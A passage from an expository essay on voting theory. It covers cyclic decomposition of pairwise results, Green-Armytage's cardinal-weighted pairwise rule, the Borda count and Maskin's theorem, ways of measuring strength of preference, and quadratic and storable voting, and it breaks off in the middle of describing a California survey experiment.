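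Groups often have only pairwise results and cannot go back to ask everyone for a scale, but they can still work out how far those results are from fitting one. Zwicker (2018), in *Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules*, explains how to split any set of pairwise results into two parts, which can be done in only one way. The first part consists of gaps that add up, as if each option had a single score, and the second consists of cycles that favour no option over the rest.

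With three options, the cyclic part is the average of the three leads, taken in order round the loop. A lead is negative when the second option in the pair is ahead.

| | A's lead over B | B's lead over C | C's lead over A | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y and Z, rankings only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X, Y and Z, ratings out of 100 | 90 | −85 | −5 | 0 |
| Baron and colleagues' voters | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.53 |

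The first row is entirely cyclic, so the rankings give no reason to choose one option over another. The second row has no cyclic part. The third row is a mixture, and subtracting its cyclic part, 0.53, from each lead leaves A ahead of B by 0.27, B ahead of C by 0.07, and A ahead of C by 0.33. The first two gaps sum to the third, apart from rounding, and A comes first.

Zwicker proves that the cyclic part is zero if and only if the gaps add up exactly, which happens if and only if they come from a single score for each option. This holds for any number of options and however detailed the ballots are. Duddy, Piggins and Zwicker (2014), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations*, show that if each voter sorts the options into two groups, such as acceptable and unacceptable, the result never has a cyclic part. Such a ballot amounts to a very crude strength scale, with 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable.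 It records far less than the decimals of Baron and colleagues' voters, but it cannot produce a cycle, because each person's numbers fit one scale.

Removing the cyclic part can change who wins a real election. In the Oakland school board election, the three margins average about 301 votes. Subtracting this average from each margin turns Hutchinson's 299-vote lead over Resnick into a deficit of about 2 votes, and leaves Resnick about 256 votes ahead of Manigo. Resnick therefore comes first, whereas disregarding the narrowest result made Hutchinson the winner.

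A result can have a cyclic part even when no cycle is visible. Duddy and colleagues imagine 30 voters and four options. Fourteen voters rank the options A, B, C, D, ten rank them B, C, D, A, and six rank them B, A, C, D. B beats every other option by majority. Suppose more voters then join in groups of four, with the rankings A, B, C, D; B, C, D, A; C, D, A, B; and D, A, B, C. Each group is balanced, because it puts every option in every position once. After two groups join, A beats every other option. After six, there is a majority cycle.

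If all these voters space their options evenly on their strength scales, at 3, 2, 1 and 0, the original 30 give A 54 points, B 76, C 40 and D 10. Each new group adds 6 points to every option, so B stays ahead however many groups join. This way of awarding points by rank is called the Borda count, and Duddy and colleagues show that its ranking depends only on the non-cyclic part.

Their example also bears on when a group should add up strengths. Baum presents strength of preference as a solution to cycles, so a group might keep majority voting and use the totals only when the majorities form a cycle. With the evenly spaced scales, it would choose B at first, A once the first eight newcomers had joined, and B again once there were 24, although the newcomers' preferences were balanced throughout. Always using the totals would avoid these reversals, but it would sometimes overrule a majority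 when there was no cycle. For example, the group would choose B after the first eight newcomers joined, even though a majority preferred A to each rival.

### Missing ratings and people without a scale

Even when everyone uses a consistent scale, cycles can return if people leave some options unrated. Suppose one person rates only A and B and puts A 10 points higher, another rates only B and C and puts B 10 points higher, and a third rates only C and A and puts C 10 points higher. If the group compares two options by averaging the rating gaps from everyone who rated both, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

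Missing ratings are common in large datasets. Jiang and colleagues mention a set of Netflix film ratings in which 99% of the possible entries were blank. Their method finds the scores whose gaps come closest to the average gaps, minimizing the squared errors. The remaining errors are the cyclic part, and the larger it is, the less reliable the ranking. For the three people who each skipped an option, the best scores are all equal and the whole result is cyclic, so the data don't support any ranking.

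Missing ratings also make the inconsistency harder to find. When people have compared every pair of options, checking the loops of three is enough, because if those add up, all longer loops do too. But if some pairs were never compared, a loop of six can fail to add up even though every loop of three does.

Parts of a ranking can be reliable even when other parts are cyclic. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a large group of food lovers might have cyclic preferences among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and also among caviar, foie gras and truffles, yet nearly all of them prefer anything in the second set to anything in the first. The order within each set would mean little, but the group could rely on the order between the sets, which is all it would need to choose a kind of restaurant.

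Jiang and colleagues also warn against treating every inconsistency as a mistake. Even one person can have cyclic preferences when judging options by several criteria. Suppose someone is choosing between three flats and always prefers the one that is better on at least two of three criteria: rent, light and quiet. Flat A is best for rent, followed by B and then C. For light the order is B, C, A, and for quiet it is C, A, B. This is Baum's table with criteria in place of people, so the person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If the group asks for a single number for each flat, the person can supply three numbers and the cycle will vanish from the totals. But the numbers would not reflect a strength of preference the person already had, because the person would first have to decide how much rent matters compared with light and quiet.

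## Two rules that use less information about strength

When a group adds up ratings, strengths of preference decide every result, even when one option would beat all the others by majority. Two rules use less information about strength. Cardinal-weighted pairwise comparison decides each choice between two options by majority and uses ratings only to break a cycle. The Borda count needs no ratings because it estimates strengths from rankings.

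### Using strengths only to break a cycle

Several voting methods break a cycle by discarding its weakest defeat. One is ranked pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987. As *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) describes it, the group accepts the pairwise defeats one at a time, from strongest to weakest, and ignores any that would create a cycle with those already accepted. Under ranked pairs, an option that beats every other always wins, and *p-orderings* (2025) adds that an option that loses to every other always finishes last.

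These methods normally measure the strength of a defeat by counting votes. Ranked pairs is therefore one of the rules that choose Hutchinson in the Oakland school board election. Green-Armytage, in *Cardinal-weighted pairwise comparison* (2004), objects that counting votes ignores how much each defeat matters to the voters. Someone who worships three candidates and detests two others can't show this on a ranked ballot. He proposes the following procedure:

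1. Each voter ranks the options and also rates them, for example from 0 to 100. The ratings must not contradict the ranking, although two options may share a rating.
2. For each pair, the option that more voters rank higher defeats the other. The ratings have no effect on this step.
3. The group gives each defeat a weight. For every voter who agrees with the result, it subtracts the loser's rating from the winner's, and then it adds up these gaps. It ignores the voters who disagree.
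4. The group applies ranked pairs, or a similar method, to the weighted defeats. If three options form a cycle, it discards the defeat with the smallest weight.

Voters may also leave an option unrated. Their rankings still help decide which option defeats which, but these voters add no weight to defeats involving that option. Missing ratings could bring back a cycle when the group averaged rating gaps, but not here, because the group discards any defeat that would complete a cycle.

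Green-Armytage's example has 100 voters and three candidates, two of them on the left.

| Voters | Ranking | Rating of Right | Rating of LeftA | Rating of LeftB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | Right, LeftB, LeftA | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| 22 | Right, LeftA, LeftB | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| 26 | LeftB, LeftA, Right | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| 21 | LeftA, LeftB, Right | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| 4 | LeftA, Right, LeftB | 50 | 100 | 0 |
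| 1 | LeftB, Right, LeftA | 50 | 0 | 100 |

The majorities form a cycle, and the largest majority has the least weight behind it.

| Defeat | Votes | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| LeftB over LeftA | 53 to 47 | 620 |
| Right over LeftB | 52 to 48 | 4,740 |
| LeftA over Right | 51 to 49 | 4,640 |

LeftB's defeat of LeftA weighs only 620 because 52 of the 53 voters who prefer LeftB rate the two 10 points apart, and the other voter adds 100. The group keeps the two heavier defeats and discards this one, so LeftA wins. If the group had counted votes instead, it would have discarded LeftA's 51 to 49 defeat of Right, and Right would have won.

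Without LeftB, LeftA would have beaten Right by 51 to 49. Under ranked pairs with vote counts, adding LeftB makes Right the winner, even though most of LeftB's supporters like Right least. With the ratings, LeftA still wins. Green-Armytage expects this to be typical, because voters usually see little difference between similar candidates, so a defeat of one by the other will be light.

Adding up the ratings also elects LeftA, but only just. LeftA gets 5,060 points, Right 5,050 and LeftB 4,850.

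### Why X, Y and Z get a different winner

The two methods disagree about X, Y and Z. With the ratings from the earlier example, in which addition chose A, the defeats have these weights:

| Defeat | Gaps that count | Weight | Gap that doesn't count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | X 95, Z 95 | 190 | Y 100 |
| C over A | Y 90, Z 5 | 95 | X 100 |
| B over C | X 5, Y 10 | 15 | Z 100 |

The group discards B's defeat of C, which leaves C undefeated, so C wins. The difference comes from X's 100-point preference for A over C, which outweighs the 95 points on the other side under addition. Under Green-Armytage's rule, Y and Z outvote X on that pair, so X's 100 points can't reverse C's defeat of A or reduce its weight.

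Green-Armytage deliberately ignores the losers' gaps. If the group subtracted them from the winners' gaps, a defeat that mattered a great deal to both sides would look close, and the group might discard it. He thinks such a defeat should be especially hard to overturn. But ignoring the losers' gaps means that two defeats can have the same weight even if the losers barely mind in one case and care intensely in the other.

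Baum's description of how X, Y and Z feel about B and C did not settle whether A or C wins under addition, but it is enough to make C the winner under Green-Armytage's rule. Suppose all three people use the full range from 0 to 100, and X and Y each prefer B to C by less than a third of that range. B's defeat of C is then always the lightest, whatever rating Z gives to A. If Baum had this rule in mind, he did not need to say "might".

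Even crude ratings can be enough to resolve a cycle. Electowiki's *Cardinal-weighted pairwise comparison* describes a version in which people rank the options and also rate each one 1 (approved) or 0 (not approved). If X, Y and Z approve of everything they rated at 50 or more, X approves of A, Y of B and C, and Z of A and C. The defeat of B by A then weighs 2, the defeat of A by C weighs 1, and the defeat of C by B weighs 0, so C wins again.

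### Majorities and strong minorities

With only two options there can be no cycle, so the group never uses the ratings. Electowiki gives an example with ratings from 0 to 10. Ten voters give A 10 and B 2, while nine give B 10 and A 0. B has the higher total, 110 points to 100, but A wins by ten votes to nine.

A weak preference of 60% would therefore always defeat a strong preference of 10% in a choice between two options. In the village voting on its old tree, the sixty people who mildly wanted parking would get it, however much the other ten loved the tree. So a group can accept Baum's remedy for cycles and still reject Yudkowsky's idea that a strong minority might counter a weak majority, although Baum was right that both involve strength of preference.

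In a cycle, whichever option the group chooses, a majority prefers another one. The weights affect only which majority is overruled. Z gets C even though X and Y both prefer B, but C could not have won without also beating A by two votes to one. An option that loses to every other can never win under this rule, however strongly a minority prefers it, though it can win if the group adds up strengths of preference instead.

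Because of this restraint, Green-Armytage's rule can still let balanced groups of newcomers change the winner. In the example from Duddy and colleagues, such newcomers made a group that used totals only for cycles switch from B to A and back to B. If voters space their ratings evenly, Green-Armytage's rule also switches from B to A after eight newcomers join. When the cycle appears, after 24 have joined, the rule stays with A rather than returning to B, because D's defeat of A is the lightest.

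### Tactical voting

Green-Armytage also hoped that the weights would discourage a tactic called burying, in which voters lower a strong rival in their ranking to create a false defeat. In one of his examples, the voters' sincere ratings are as follows, and their sincere rankings match:

| Voters | Rating of A | Rating of B | Rating of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| 44 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
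| 5 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| 5 | 0 | 50 | 100 |

A beats B by 51 to 49 and easily beats C, the last choice of 90% of the voters. But if B's 44 main supporters pretend to prefer C to A, C defeats A by 54 to 46, which creates a cycle. A's defeat of B is now the weakest by number of votes, so the group discards it and B wins.

The tactic fails when the group uses the ratings. In a cycle of three options, each voter adds at most 100 points to the three defeats combined, so 100 voters add at most 10,000. The lightest defeat can therefore weigh at most a third of that, about 3,333. A's defeat of B weighs 4,390, so it can't be the lightest. The group keeps it, and B can't win. If the 44 rate C high enough that the group also keeps C's false defeat of A, they elect C, whom they like least.

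The protection is only partial. In another of Green-Armytage's examples, A's defeat of B has a weight of only 2,040, and ten voters elect B by burying A. Another 23 voters, who rank the candidates C, A, B, can make A win again by raising their rating of A from 40 to 100. This doesn't change their rankings or which candidate wins any pair. Green-Armytage thinks this makes the counter-tactic safer than one that requires voters to misstate their rankings, but the 23 voters still have to exaggerate their ratings and know what the others are doing.

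### Whether the rule compares people

Green-Armytage wants each voter's ratings to show which of their own preferences matter most to them. He writes that the point of the ratings "is not to do interpersonal comparison of utilities". All voters have the same range of ratings, so they have roughly the same voting power.

But the group still adds one person's points to another's, so how much each person's points count can decide the winner. Suppose X, Y and Z keep their rankings and each give 100 to their first choice, 50 to their second and 0 to their third. All three defeats weigh 100. If X's points counted for 10% more than the others', A's defeat of B and B's defeat of C would each weigh 105, while C's defeat of A would still weigh 100. The group would discard C's defeat of A, and A would win. Treating everyone's points as equal is therefore a choice that affects the result. It is a normalisation,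 a rule that puts everyone's strength scale into common units.

In other cases the choice hardly matters. With the original ratings, C wins under Green-Armytage's rule unless X's points are worth more than 17 times as much as everyone else's (or Y's more than 18.5 times). Under addition, A's lead over C disappears if X's points are worth less than 95% of the others'. In this example, a group that is unsure how to compare people would have much less to worry about with Green-Armytage's rule. When there is no cycle, the weights have no effect on that rule's result.

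Green-Armytage could reply that the common range shares out influence and doesn't measure whose feelings are stronger. One of his optional steps supports this reading. Once the group knows which options are in the cycle, it can rescale each voter's ratings of those options so that the favourite gets 100 and the least favourite gets 0. Ratings of 50, 20 and 10 become 100, 25 and 0. This gives everyone an equal say in breaking the cycle, but it also removes any sign that a voter hardly minds which of the three wins. Someone comparing people's feelings would want to keep that information.

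However, he also argues that a group should discard the defeats "of least importance to the voters". Judging which defeat matters least to the voters as a whole requires comparing how much it matters to one voter with how much it matters to another. His claim is correct if the ratings are only a way for each voter to use an equal share of influence, but not if the total weight is supposed to measure how much a defeat matters.

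### Estimating strength from rankings

The Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda published in 1781, requires only rankings. Each place in a ranking is worth one point less than the place above it, so with three options a first choice gets three points, a second choice two and a third choice one. This amounts to assuming that everyone's preferences are equally strong between each pair of neighbouring options in their ranking.

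Maskin (2024) argues in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* that a ranking contains some evidence about strength of preference. If someone ranks a third option, z, between x and y, this suggests a wider gap between x and y than if z came above or below them both. Maskin would rather infer strengths this way than ask for them, because he doubts that anyone can check what people report.

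To see why, suppose an observer knows that a person rates three options 100, 60 and 0, but not which option gets which number. If z is in the middle, x and y must be 100 points apart. If z is last, they are 40 apart, and if z is first, they are 60 apart. Whatever the three numbers are, the gap between the top and bottom options is larger than the gap between either of them and the middle one. So an observer with no reason to treat the options differently should expect x and y to be further apart when z is between them. Maskin thinks this is a reasonable position for a society that must choose its voting rule before it knows what the options will be.

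He notes that rankings alone support no other inference of this kind. For instance, they don't show whether x and y are further apart when z is above both or below both. Using a scale of 100, 40 and 0 instead of 100, 60 and 0 would reverse the answer.

Two of Maskin's scenarios show how the Borda count uses this evidence. In both, 55% of voters rank the options y, x, z. The other 45% rank them x, z, y in one scenario and x, y, z in the other. For every hundred voters, the points are:

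| Ranking of the 45% | Points for x | Points for y | Points for z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, z, y | 245 | 210 | 145 | x |
| x, y, z | 245 | 255 | 100 | y |

In both cases 45% prefer x to y and 55% prefer y to x, but the winner changes. When the minority ranks z between x and y, each minority voter gives x two points more than y, while each majority voter gives y one point more than x. For every 100 voters, x gains 90 points on y from the minority and loses 55 from the majority, so x finishes ahead of y.

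So the Borda count, unlike Green-Armytage's rule, can let a minority defeat a majority even without a cycle, provided there are enough options. With two options, it is the same as majority voting. For 10 people to outweigh 60 opponents who rank the two options next to each other, each of the 10 must place them at least seven places apart, which takes at least eight options. The minority would then win because of how many other options were on the ballot, whereas in Yudkowsky's example it wins because it cares more.

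### Maskin's weaker independence condition

The change of winner breaks Arrow's independence condition, because the group's ranking of x and y changes when nobody's ranking of x and y does. Maskin values the condition mainly because it prevents spoilers. In an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries, 40% of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio. If the candidate with the most first places wins, Trump wins with 40%, although 60% prefer Kasich to him. If the 25% had ranked Rubio last instead of first, Kasich would have won with 60% of first places.

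Maskin therefore relaxes the condition only enough to allow his evidence about strength. Under his modified independence condition, the group's ranking of two options may depend on how each person ranks them and on how many other options that person places between them. The 25% never place Rubio between Kasich and Trump, so if they move Rubio from first to last, the group's ranking of Kasich and Trump must not change. A rule that counts only first places breaks the modified condition, and so does a runoff between the two candidates with the most first places.

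The Borda count meets it. Maskin proves that, in a very large electorate, it is also the only rule that meets the modified condition together with six others:

- The rule must produce a group ranking for any combination of individual rankings.
- It must treat all voters alike.
- It must treat all options alike.
- If x rises against y in someone's ranking, x must not fall against y in the group's. If the two were tied, x must now be ahead.
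- If the electorate divides into parts and each part, taken alone, produces the same ranking without ties, the option at the top of that ranking must also come first for the whole electorate. Maskin calls this ranking consistency.
- The group's preference must not switch from x to y, as the shares of voters gradually change, without passing through a tie.

Part of the proof uses Condorcet's cycle. Suppose every voter has one of the three rankings in Baum's table. If each ranking has a third of the voters, A and B must tie by symmetry. Voters with X's ranking (A, B, C) and voters with Z's (C, A, B) both place A directly above B, so under the modified condition they are interchangeable when the electorate compares A with B. A and B must therefore tie whenever these voters together make up two-thirds of the electorate. A must rank above B if their share is larger, and below B if it is smaller.

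The Borda count also does this, because each of these voters gives A one point more than B, and each of the others gives B two points more than A. This weighting also explains why the count can't produce a cycle here. Every voter agrees with exactly two of the three defeats in the loop, so the shares of voters who agree with each defeat add up to two. All three shares can exceed a half, which is how majority voting produces a cycle, but they can't all exceed two-thirds.

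In Baum's table each share is exactly two-thirds, so each option gets six points (3 + 2 + 1) and the Borda count is a three-way tie. If a second person with X's ranking joined, A would win with nine points to B's eight and C's seven. But with one person for each ranking, the count cannot use the information about strength that Baum had in mind.

### How good the estimate is

Maskin's argument shows that the gap between two options is likely to be wider when a voter ranks another option between them, but not how much wider. The Borda count doubles the gap when there is one option in between. In Green-Armytage's election, 26 voters rank LeftB between Right and LeftA, and they rate Right and LeftA 100 points apart. Another 22 rank Right directly above LeftA and rate them 90 points apart. The gap is wider with an option in between, as Maskin's argument implies, but only by about a tenth, far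 less than the doubling in the Borda count.

The error puts LeftA last with 198 points, even though LeftA has the highest total when the group adds up the ratings. Right and LeftB tie for first with 201 points each. So under the Borda count, too, LeftA loses because LeftB entered.

Marginal Revolution's *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025) concludes from Maskin's theorem that, given his other conditions, the Borda count is the only method that measures strength of preference while avoiding "defects such as a spoilers". This is true only in Maskin's narrow sense of "spoiler", a candidate who changes the result between two others by moving from the bottom of some voters' rankings to the top. LeftB changes the result from the middle of the rankings. In Maskin's scenario, no voter ranks z first, but x would lose to y by 45% to 55% if z withdrew. Maskin regards z's position as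 useful evidence about strength of preference, which is plausible when z is a distinct option but less so when z is a near-copy of x or y.

The Borda count also weighs different people's preferences against each other, as Maskin acknowledges. One person who ranks x two places above y cancels out two people who rank y one place above x. None of his conditions mentions such comparisons, but together they imply this one. A group that uses the Borda count doesn't have to ask people how strong their preferences are, but it still has to decide how much one person's preference counts against another's.

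### Other rules that meet relaxed conditions

Maskin's theorem depends on the full list of conditions. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs a rule for three options that differs from the Borda count. It meets the modified independence condition, treats all voters equally and all options equally, and never penalises an option for rising in someone's ranking.

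Gendler's rule divides the voters into two camps. One contains everyone whose ranking follows the loop A, B, C, A, starting at any point, and the other contains those whose ranking follows it backwards. To compare two options, the group multiplies the Borda lead in each camp by a number that grows with the camp's size, so the larger camp gets extra influence.

Gendler gives an example with 31 voters in two camps. In the first, 19 voters rank A one place above B and 8 rank B two places above A, so A leads by 3. In the second, 4 voters rank B one place above A, so B leads by 4. The Borda count adds these opposing leads and puts B ahead by 1. Gendler's rule first multiplies each lead by 62 plus the size of the camp. A's lead becomes 3 × 89 = 267 and B's becomes 4 × 66 = 264, so A is ahead.

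The published version of Maskin's theorem excludes such rules by requiring ranking consistency. Under these rules, a camp's extra influence depends on its size in the whole electorate, so separate parts of the electorate can agree on a ranking and still get a different winner when they vote together. Maskin presents ranking consistency as a mild requirement because every voting method he knows of in use meets it. Someone willing to give up this condition could still reject the Borda count for three options.

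Gendler's follow-up, *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024), proves that with four or more options, only the Borda count meets the conditions, even without ranking consistency. The proof requires only the modified condition, equal treatment of voters and options, and that a unanimous preference prevail. It covers electorates of any finite size, which Maskin had left as an open question. With three options, each ranking belongs wholly to one camp, and its gaps show which, but with a fourth option, one ranking can contain gaps of both kinds, so a rule that looks only at gaps can no longer separate the camps.

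Gendler's alternative for three options doesn't help with Baum's table either. X, Y and Z all belong to the same camp, so the extra influence makes no difference. Gendler proves that when all the voters' rankings follow one loop, only two rules treat all voters equally, treat all options equally, meet the modified condition and never penalise an option for rising in the rankings. One is the Borda count, and the other declares a tie in every election.

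## Measuring how strongly a person holds a view

Unlike the Borda count, Baum's remedy needs people's actual strengths of preference, and Baum accepts that this puts "a greater burden on measurement". Besides ranking m options, each person must give the sizes of the m − 1 gaps between neighbouring options, which means two gaps for three options and nine for ten.

Point gaps of the same size must also represent equally strong preferences wherever they appear. Ann put the noodle bar 5 points above the café and the café 95 points above the canteen. The group can use her numbers only if she cares nineteen times as much about avoiding the canteen as about getting noodles. If the group votes on several questions, 5 points about lunch must also represent as strong a preference as 5 points about whether to move office. Ranking the options requires less, because Ann only has to know which of any two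 she prefers.

### Ratings, lotteries and payments

The simplest method is to ask people for ratings, but their answers also reflect how they use numbers. Some people never rate anything above 80 out of 100, and others use only the ends of the scale. On political questions, some may tick "strongly agree" because their party expects it. The steps on the scale may also be unequal. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object that one rise of four steps on a five-point scale need not be worth four rises of one step each. A simpler form takes less effort to fill in, but *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) notes that simpler ballots on public spending capture coarser preferences.

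John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a method in 1944 that replaces ratings with choices between lotteries. For Ann, it would work like this:

1. Give her favourite, the noodle bar, 100 points and her least favourite, the canteen, 0.
2. Offer her either the café for certain or a ticket that gives her the noodle bar with probability p and the canteen otherwise.
3. Vary p until she doesn't mind which she gets. The café's rating is then 100 × p.

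If Ann is indifferent when p is 0.95, the café gets 95 points, which matches the number she wrote down. Ben, who badly wants noodles, would take the ticket at a much lower p. If he is indifferent at 0.05, the café gets 5 points on his scale. Neither of them has to come up with a score, and the same steps would work for a fourth or fifth restaurant.

However, the answer also depends on a person's attitude to risk. Suppose Carla's liking for the café is exactly halfway between her liking for the other two, but she hates gambling. She might refuse the ticket until it gave her an 80% chance of noodles, and the café would then get 80 points instead of 50. Someone with the same feelings about the food who enjoys gambling might accept the ticket at 30%. Maskin thinks that attitudes to risk have "dubious moral relevance" when the options involve no uncertainty, as in an election between candidates.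 His objection is weaker when the decision is itself a gamble, such as whether to build on a flood plain, because the group then needs to know how willing people are to take the risk.

Another method is to ask how much people would pay to get one option instead of another. Money has units of a fixed size, so a £5 gap is five times a £1 gap, provided each extra pound matters equally to the person. Whitfill and Slocum make this assumption throughout. It is fairly safe for one person and small sums, but it fails when the group adds up payments from rich and poor people. If Ann would pay £20 to avoid the canteen and Ben would pay £4, she may dread it more or she may have more money. Casella and Sanchez (2022), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, warn that voting schemes based on payments tie people's influence to their "economic power".

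A group can avoid this problem by giving everyone the same number of votes to divide among several questions, so that no one can claim that everything is vital. But the number of votes Ann gives to lunch then depends on what else is on the ballot. If another question is whether to close her department, she may have no votes left for lunch, even though she dreads the canteen as much as before.

### How the method changes the answer

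As evidence that the method matters, Baum cites estimated discount rates ranging from −6% a year to infinity, which come from Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue's *Time Discounting* (2002). Someone who is indifferent between $100 now and $120 in a year has a discount rate of 20%. The range of estimates did not narrow as researchers gained experience.

Some of this range comes from compounding short-term rates over a year. Several of the highest rates are from experiments with delays of days or weeks, and a person who wants 10% extra for waiting one week has an annual rate of about 14,000%. Other differences come from influences besides impatience, such as inflation or doubt about whether the money will arrive. In one study, respondents who had lived through three-digit inflation had to imagine that an institute owed them money but was "temporarily short of funds". Any who asked for a lot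 more in return for waiting may have been cautious rather than impatient.

These explanations can't account for differences that appear when researchers change only the question. In one experiment, people were asked what sum in thirty years would be as good as $100 today, and the median answer was $10,000. When asked what sum today would be as good as $100 in thirty years, they gave a median answer of $50. The first answer implies that a dollar in thirty years is worth a hundredth of a dollar today, an annual discount rate of about 17%. The second implies that it is worth half, a rate of about 2%.

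In another experiment, one group of students would pay about as much for a $100 restaurant voucher they could use at once as a second group would pay for one that started in six months. But the students with the later voucher would pay $10 to use it six months earlier, and those with the immediate voucher wanted $23 to wait. People seem to care about a delay mainly when someone draws their attention to it.

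Frederick and colleagues doubt that a single, stable attitude to time lies behind all these answers, partly because people's discount rates for money and for health are only weakly related. If they are right, better measurement would not help much, because there would be no one true rate to find. Discount rates may be an unusually hard case, since inflation, interest and risk all affect money over time, so the wide range of estimates probably overstates how unreliable ordinary ratings of three options would be. The answers of $10,000 and $50 are more worrying, because a group could have asked the question either way round and thought it was measuring the same thing.

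Some methods are still better than others. In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) randomly assigned American respondents to three kinds of survey. Some respondents answered on ordinary scales of agreement, and others also said how important each issue was to them personally. The rest had a fixed budget of points to use on votes for or against each position, and the points required rose with the square of the number of votes. The importance questions and the vote budget both identified people who cared enough to act on their opinions better than the plain scales did. A group could therefore improve on plain ratings by adding a question about importance. However, acting on an opinion takes time and effort, which some people can spare more easily than others, so it is an imperfect test of strength.

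### Checking what people report

If Ann says she prefers the café to the canteen, anyone who doubts her can offer her both and see which she takes. Maskin points out that no known experiment can similarly test her claim that the gap is 95 points. Lotteries come closest, but they also measure her attitude to risk.

Choices between bundles can partly check people's reports of how strongly they prefer something. Whitfill and Slocum showed people a pair of answers to each of three questions and asked which answer was better and how much they would pay for it. They then asked each person to choose between two sets of three answers. A method that used the payments predicted the preferred set in 90% of 401 cases, while one that used only the earlier choices predicted it in 83%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the one that used payments was right 92% of the time. So the stated strengths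 helped predict a choice the researchers could observe. But the check works only within one person's preferences, and only if that person's view of one question doesn't depend on the others.

On public questions, people's rankings are nearly as hard to verify as their strengths of preference. A researcher can offer Ann a lunch to see whether she takes it, but can't offer a single voter the abolition of the death penalty. The more important difference between rankings and strengths is what people can gain by misreporting them.

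People can gain by exaggerating when a group adds up how strongly its members feel, whereas in a majority vote between two options nobody gains by voting for the one they like less. Suppose that in the village with the old tree, the sixty people who mildly want parking rate it 10 points above the tree, and the ten who love the tree rate it 70 points above parking. If everyone rates honestly, the tree wins by 700 points to 600. But each of the sixty could claim the maximum gap of 100 points, which would raise their total to 6,000, while the ten could raise theirs to only 1,000. Once everyone uses the ends of the scale, the result is the same as in a majority vote.

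A small exaggeration can be enough when there are three options. In the earlier example of adding up ratings, A beat C by 195 points to 190, and Y had given 100 to B, 90 to C and 0 to A. If Y raises C to 100, C wins by 200 to 195, and Y gets a second choice instead of a last one. Z, whose favourite is C, could achieve the same by lowering A from 95 to 89. The winner now depends on who exaggerates. (Voters can also gain by misstating their rankings when there are three or more options, as the tactic of burying a rival showed.)

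Economists have designed payments that make honesty the best strategy. In the scheme that William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed, people state what a result is worth to them in money, and the side with the higher total wins. Anyone whose statement changed the result pays the amount that the others lost by the change. Suppose plan A is worth £100 to X, while plan B is worth £60 to Y and £30 to Z. Plan A wins by £100 to £90. Without X, plan B would have won, so X pays the £90 that Y and Z lost. If plan A had been worth only £80 to X, X could still have won by claiming £100, but would have paid £90 for something worth £80.

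Casella and Sanchez note that such schemes have trouble with collusion and bankruptcy. In this example, Y and Z could agree to claim £200 each. Plan B would win, and neither would pay anything, because it would still have won if either one had been left out. Even when everyone is honest, rich people can afford to state larger amounts.

### Quadratic voting and storable votes

People who rate options lose nothing by giving extreme answers, so *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) describes their votes as "free". Under quadratic voting, people buy votes with credits, and n votes cost n² credits. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9, so each additional vote costs more than the one before.

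Charging n² credits for n votes makes people buy votes in proportion to how much they care. If every vote has the same small chance, q, of changing the result, n votes are worth q × v × n credits to someone who values winning at v credits. Their value minus their cost is largest when n = qv/2, so a person who cares twice as much buys twice as many votes. If n votes cost only n credits, anyone with qv above 1 would buy as many as they could afford, and everyone else would buy none. Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl state in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (2014) that squaring is the only pricing rule that makes votes proportional to strength of preference.

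In the village, if the sixty people who want parking buy one vote each, the ten who care seven times as much buy seven each, spending 49 credits per person. The tree stays by 70 votes to 60. Anyone who exaggerates must spend more credits, since an eighth vote would take another 15.

The argument assumes that everyone's votes have the same chance of changing the result. Lalley and Weyl show that this is false once all voters take account of what the others will do. They prove that quadratic voting nevertheless becomes efficient as the electorate grows, meaning that the side that values winning more in total tends to win. But if people buy votes with real money, the rich again have more influence.

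Giving everyone the same number of artificial credits to use across several questions avoids this. With 100 credits, someone whose strengths of preference on two questions are 3 and 4 should cast six votes on the first and eight on the second, which uses 6² + 8² = 100 credits. Someone whose strengths are 30 and 40 should cast the same votes. The votes show which question matters more to each person, but not that the second person cares ten times as much as the first.

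Storable votes are simpler, because each extra vote a person puts on a question uses up only one vote from their supply. In one version, everyone has a regular vote on each question and a bonus vote to add to any of them. When Casella, Gelman and Palfrey tested storable votes in the laboratory, in *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, people did not follow the theoretically best strategy, but they used more votes on the decisions that mattered more to them. The benefits were close to the theoretical predictions. In *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections*, Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2008) used survey responses to estimate the effect of a bonus vote in real contests. In their estimates, when the minority had particularly strong preferences, it had a 15–30% chance of winning at least one contest.

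Both methods suit yes-or-no questions better than cycles. Suppose X, Y and Z vote on each pair of options, and each adds a bonus vote to the pair they care about most. On any strength scale, the largest gap is between a person's first and last choices, so X adds a vote for A against C, Y for B against A, and Z for C against B. Every pair is then tied at two votes to two. The bonus votes remove the cycle but can't produce a winner, however strong each person's preferences are. Quadratic votes could break the tie, because in theory each person's votes on a pair are proportional to the gap they see between the two options.

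### A test on four California propositions

Casella and Sanchez tried both methods on real political questions. In May 2016 they recruited 647 Californians online and asked how they would vote on four propositions that campaigners were preparing for the state ballot. The topics were bilingual education, reporting undocumented immigrants to the federal authorities, teachers' tenure, and public votes on large infrastructure projects. Each person also divided 100 points among the propositions to show how important each one was. The researchers then randomly assigned people to storable votes or quadratic voting. To encourage careful voting, the researchers promised $250 to an organisation working in favour of any proposition that passed.

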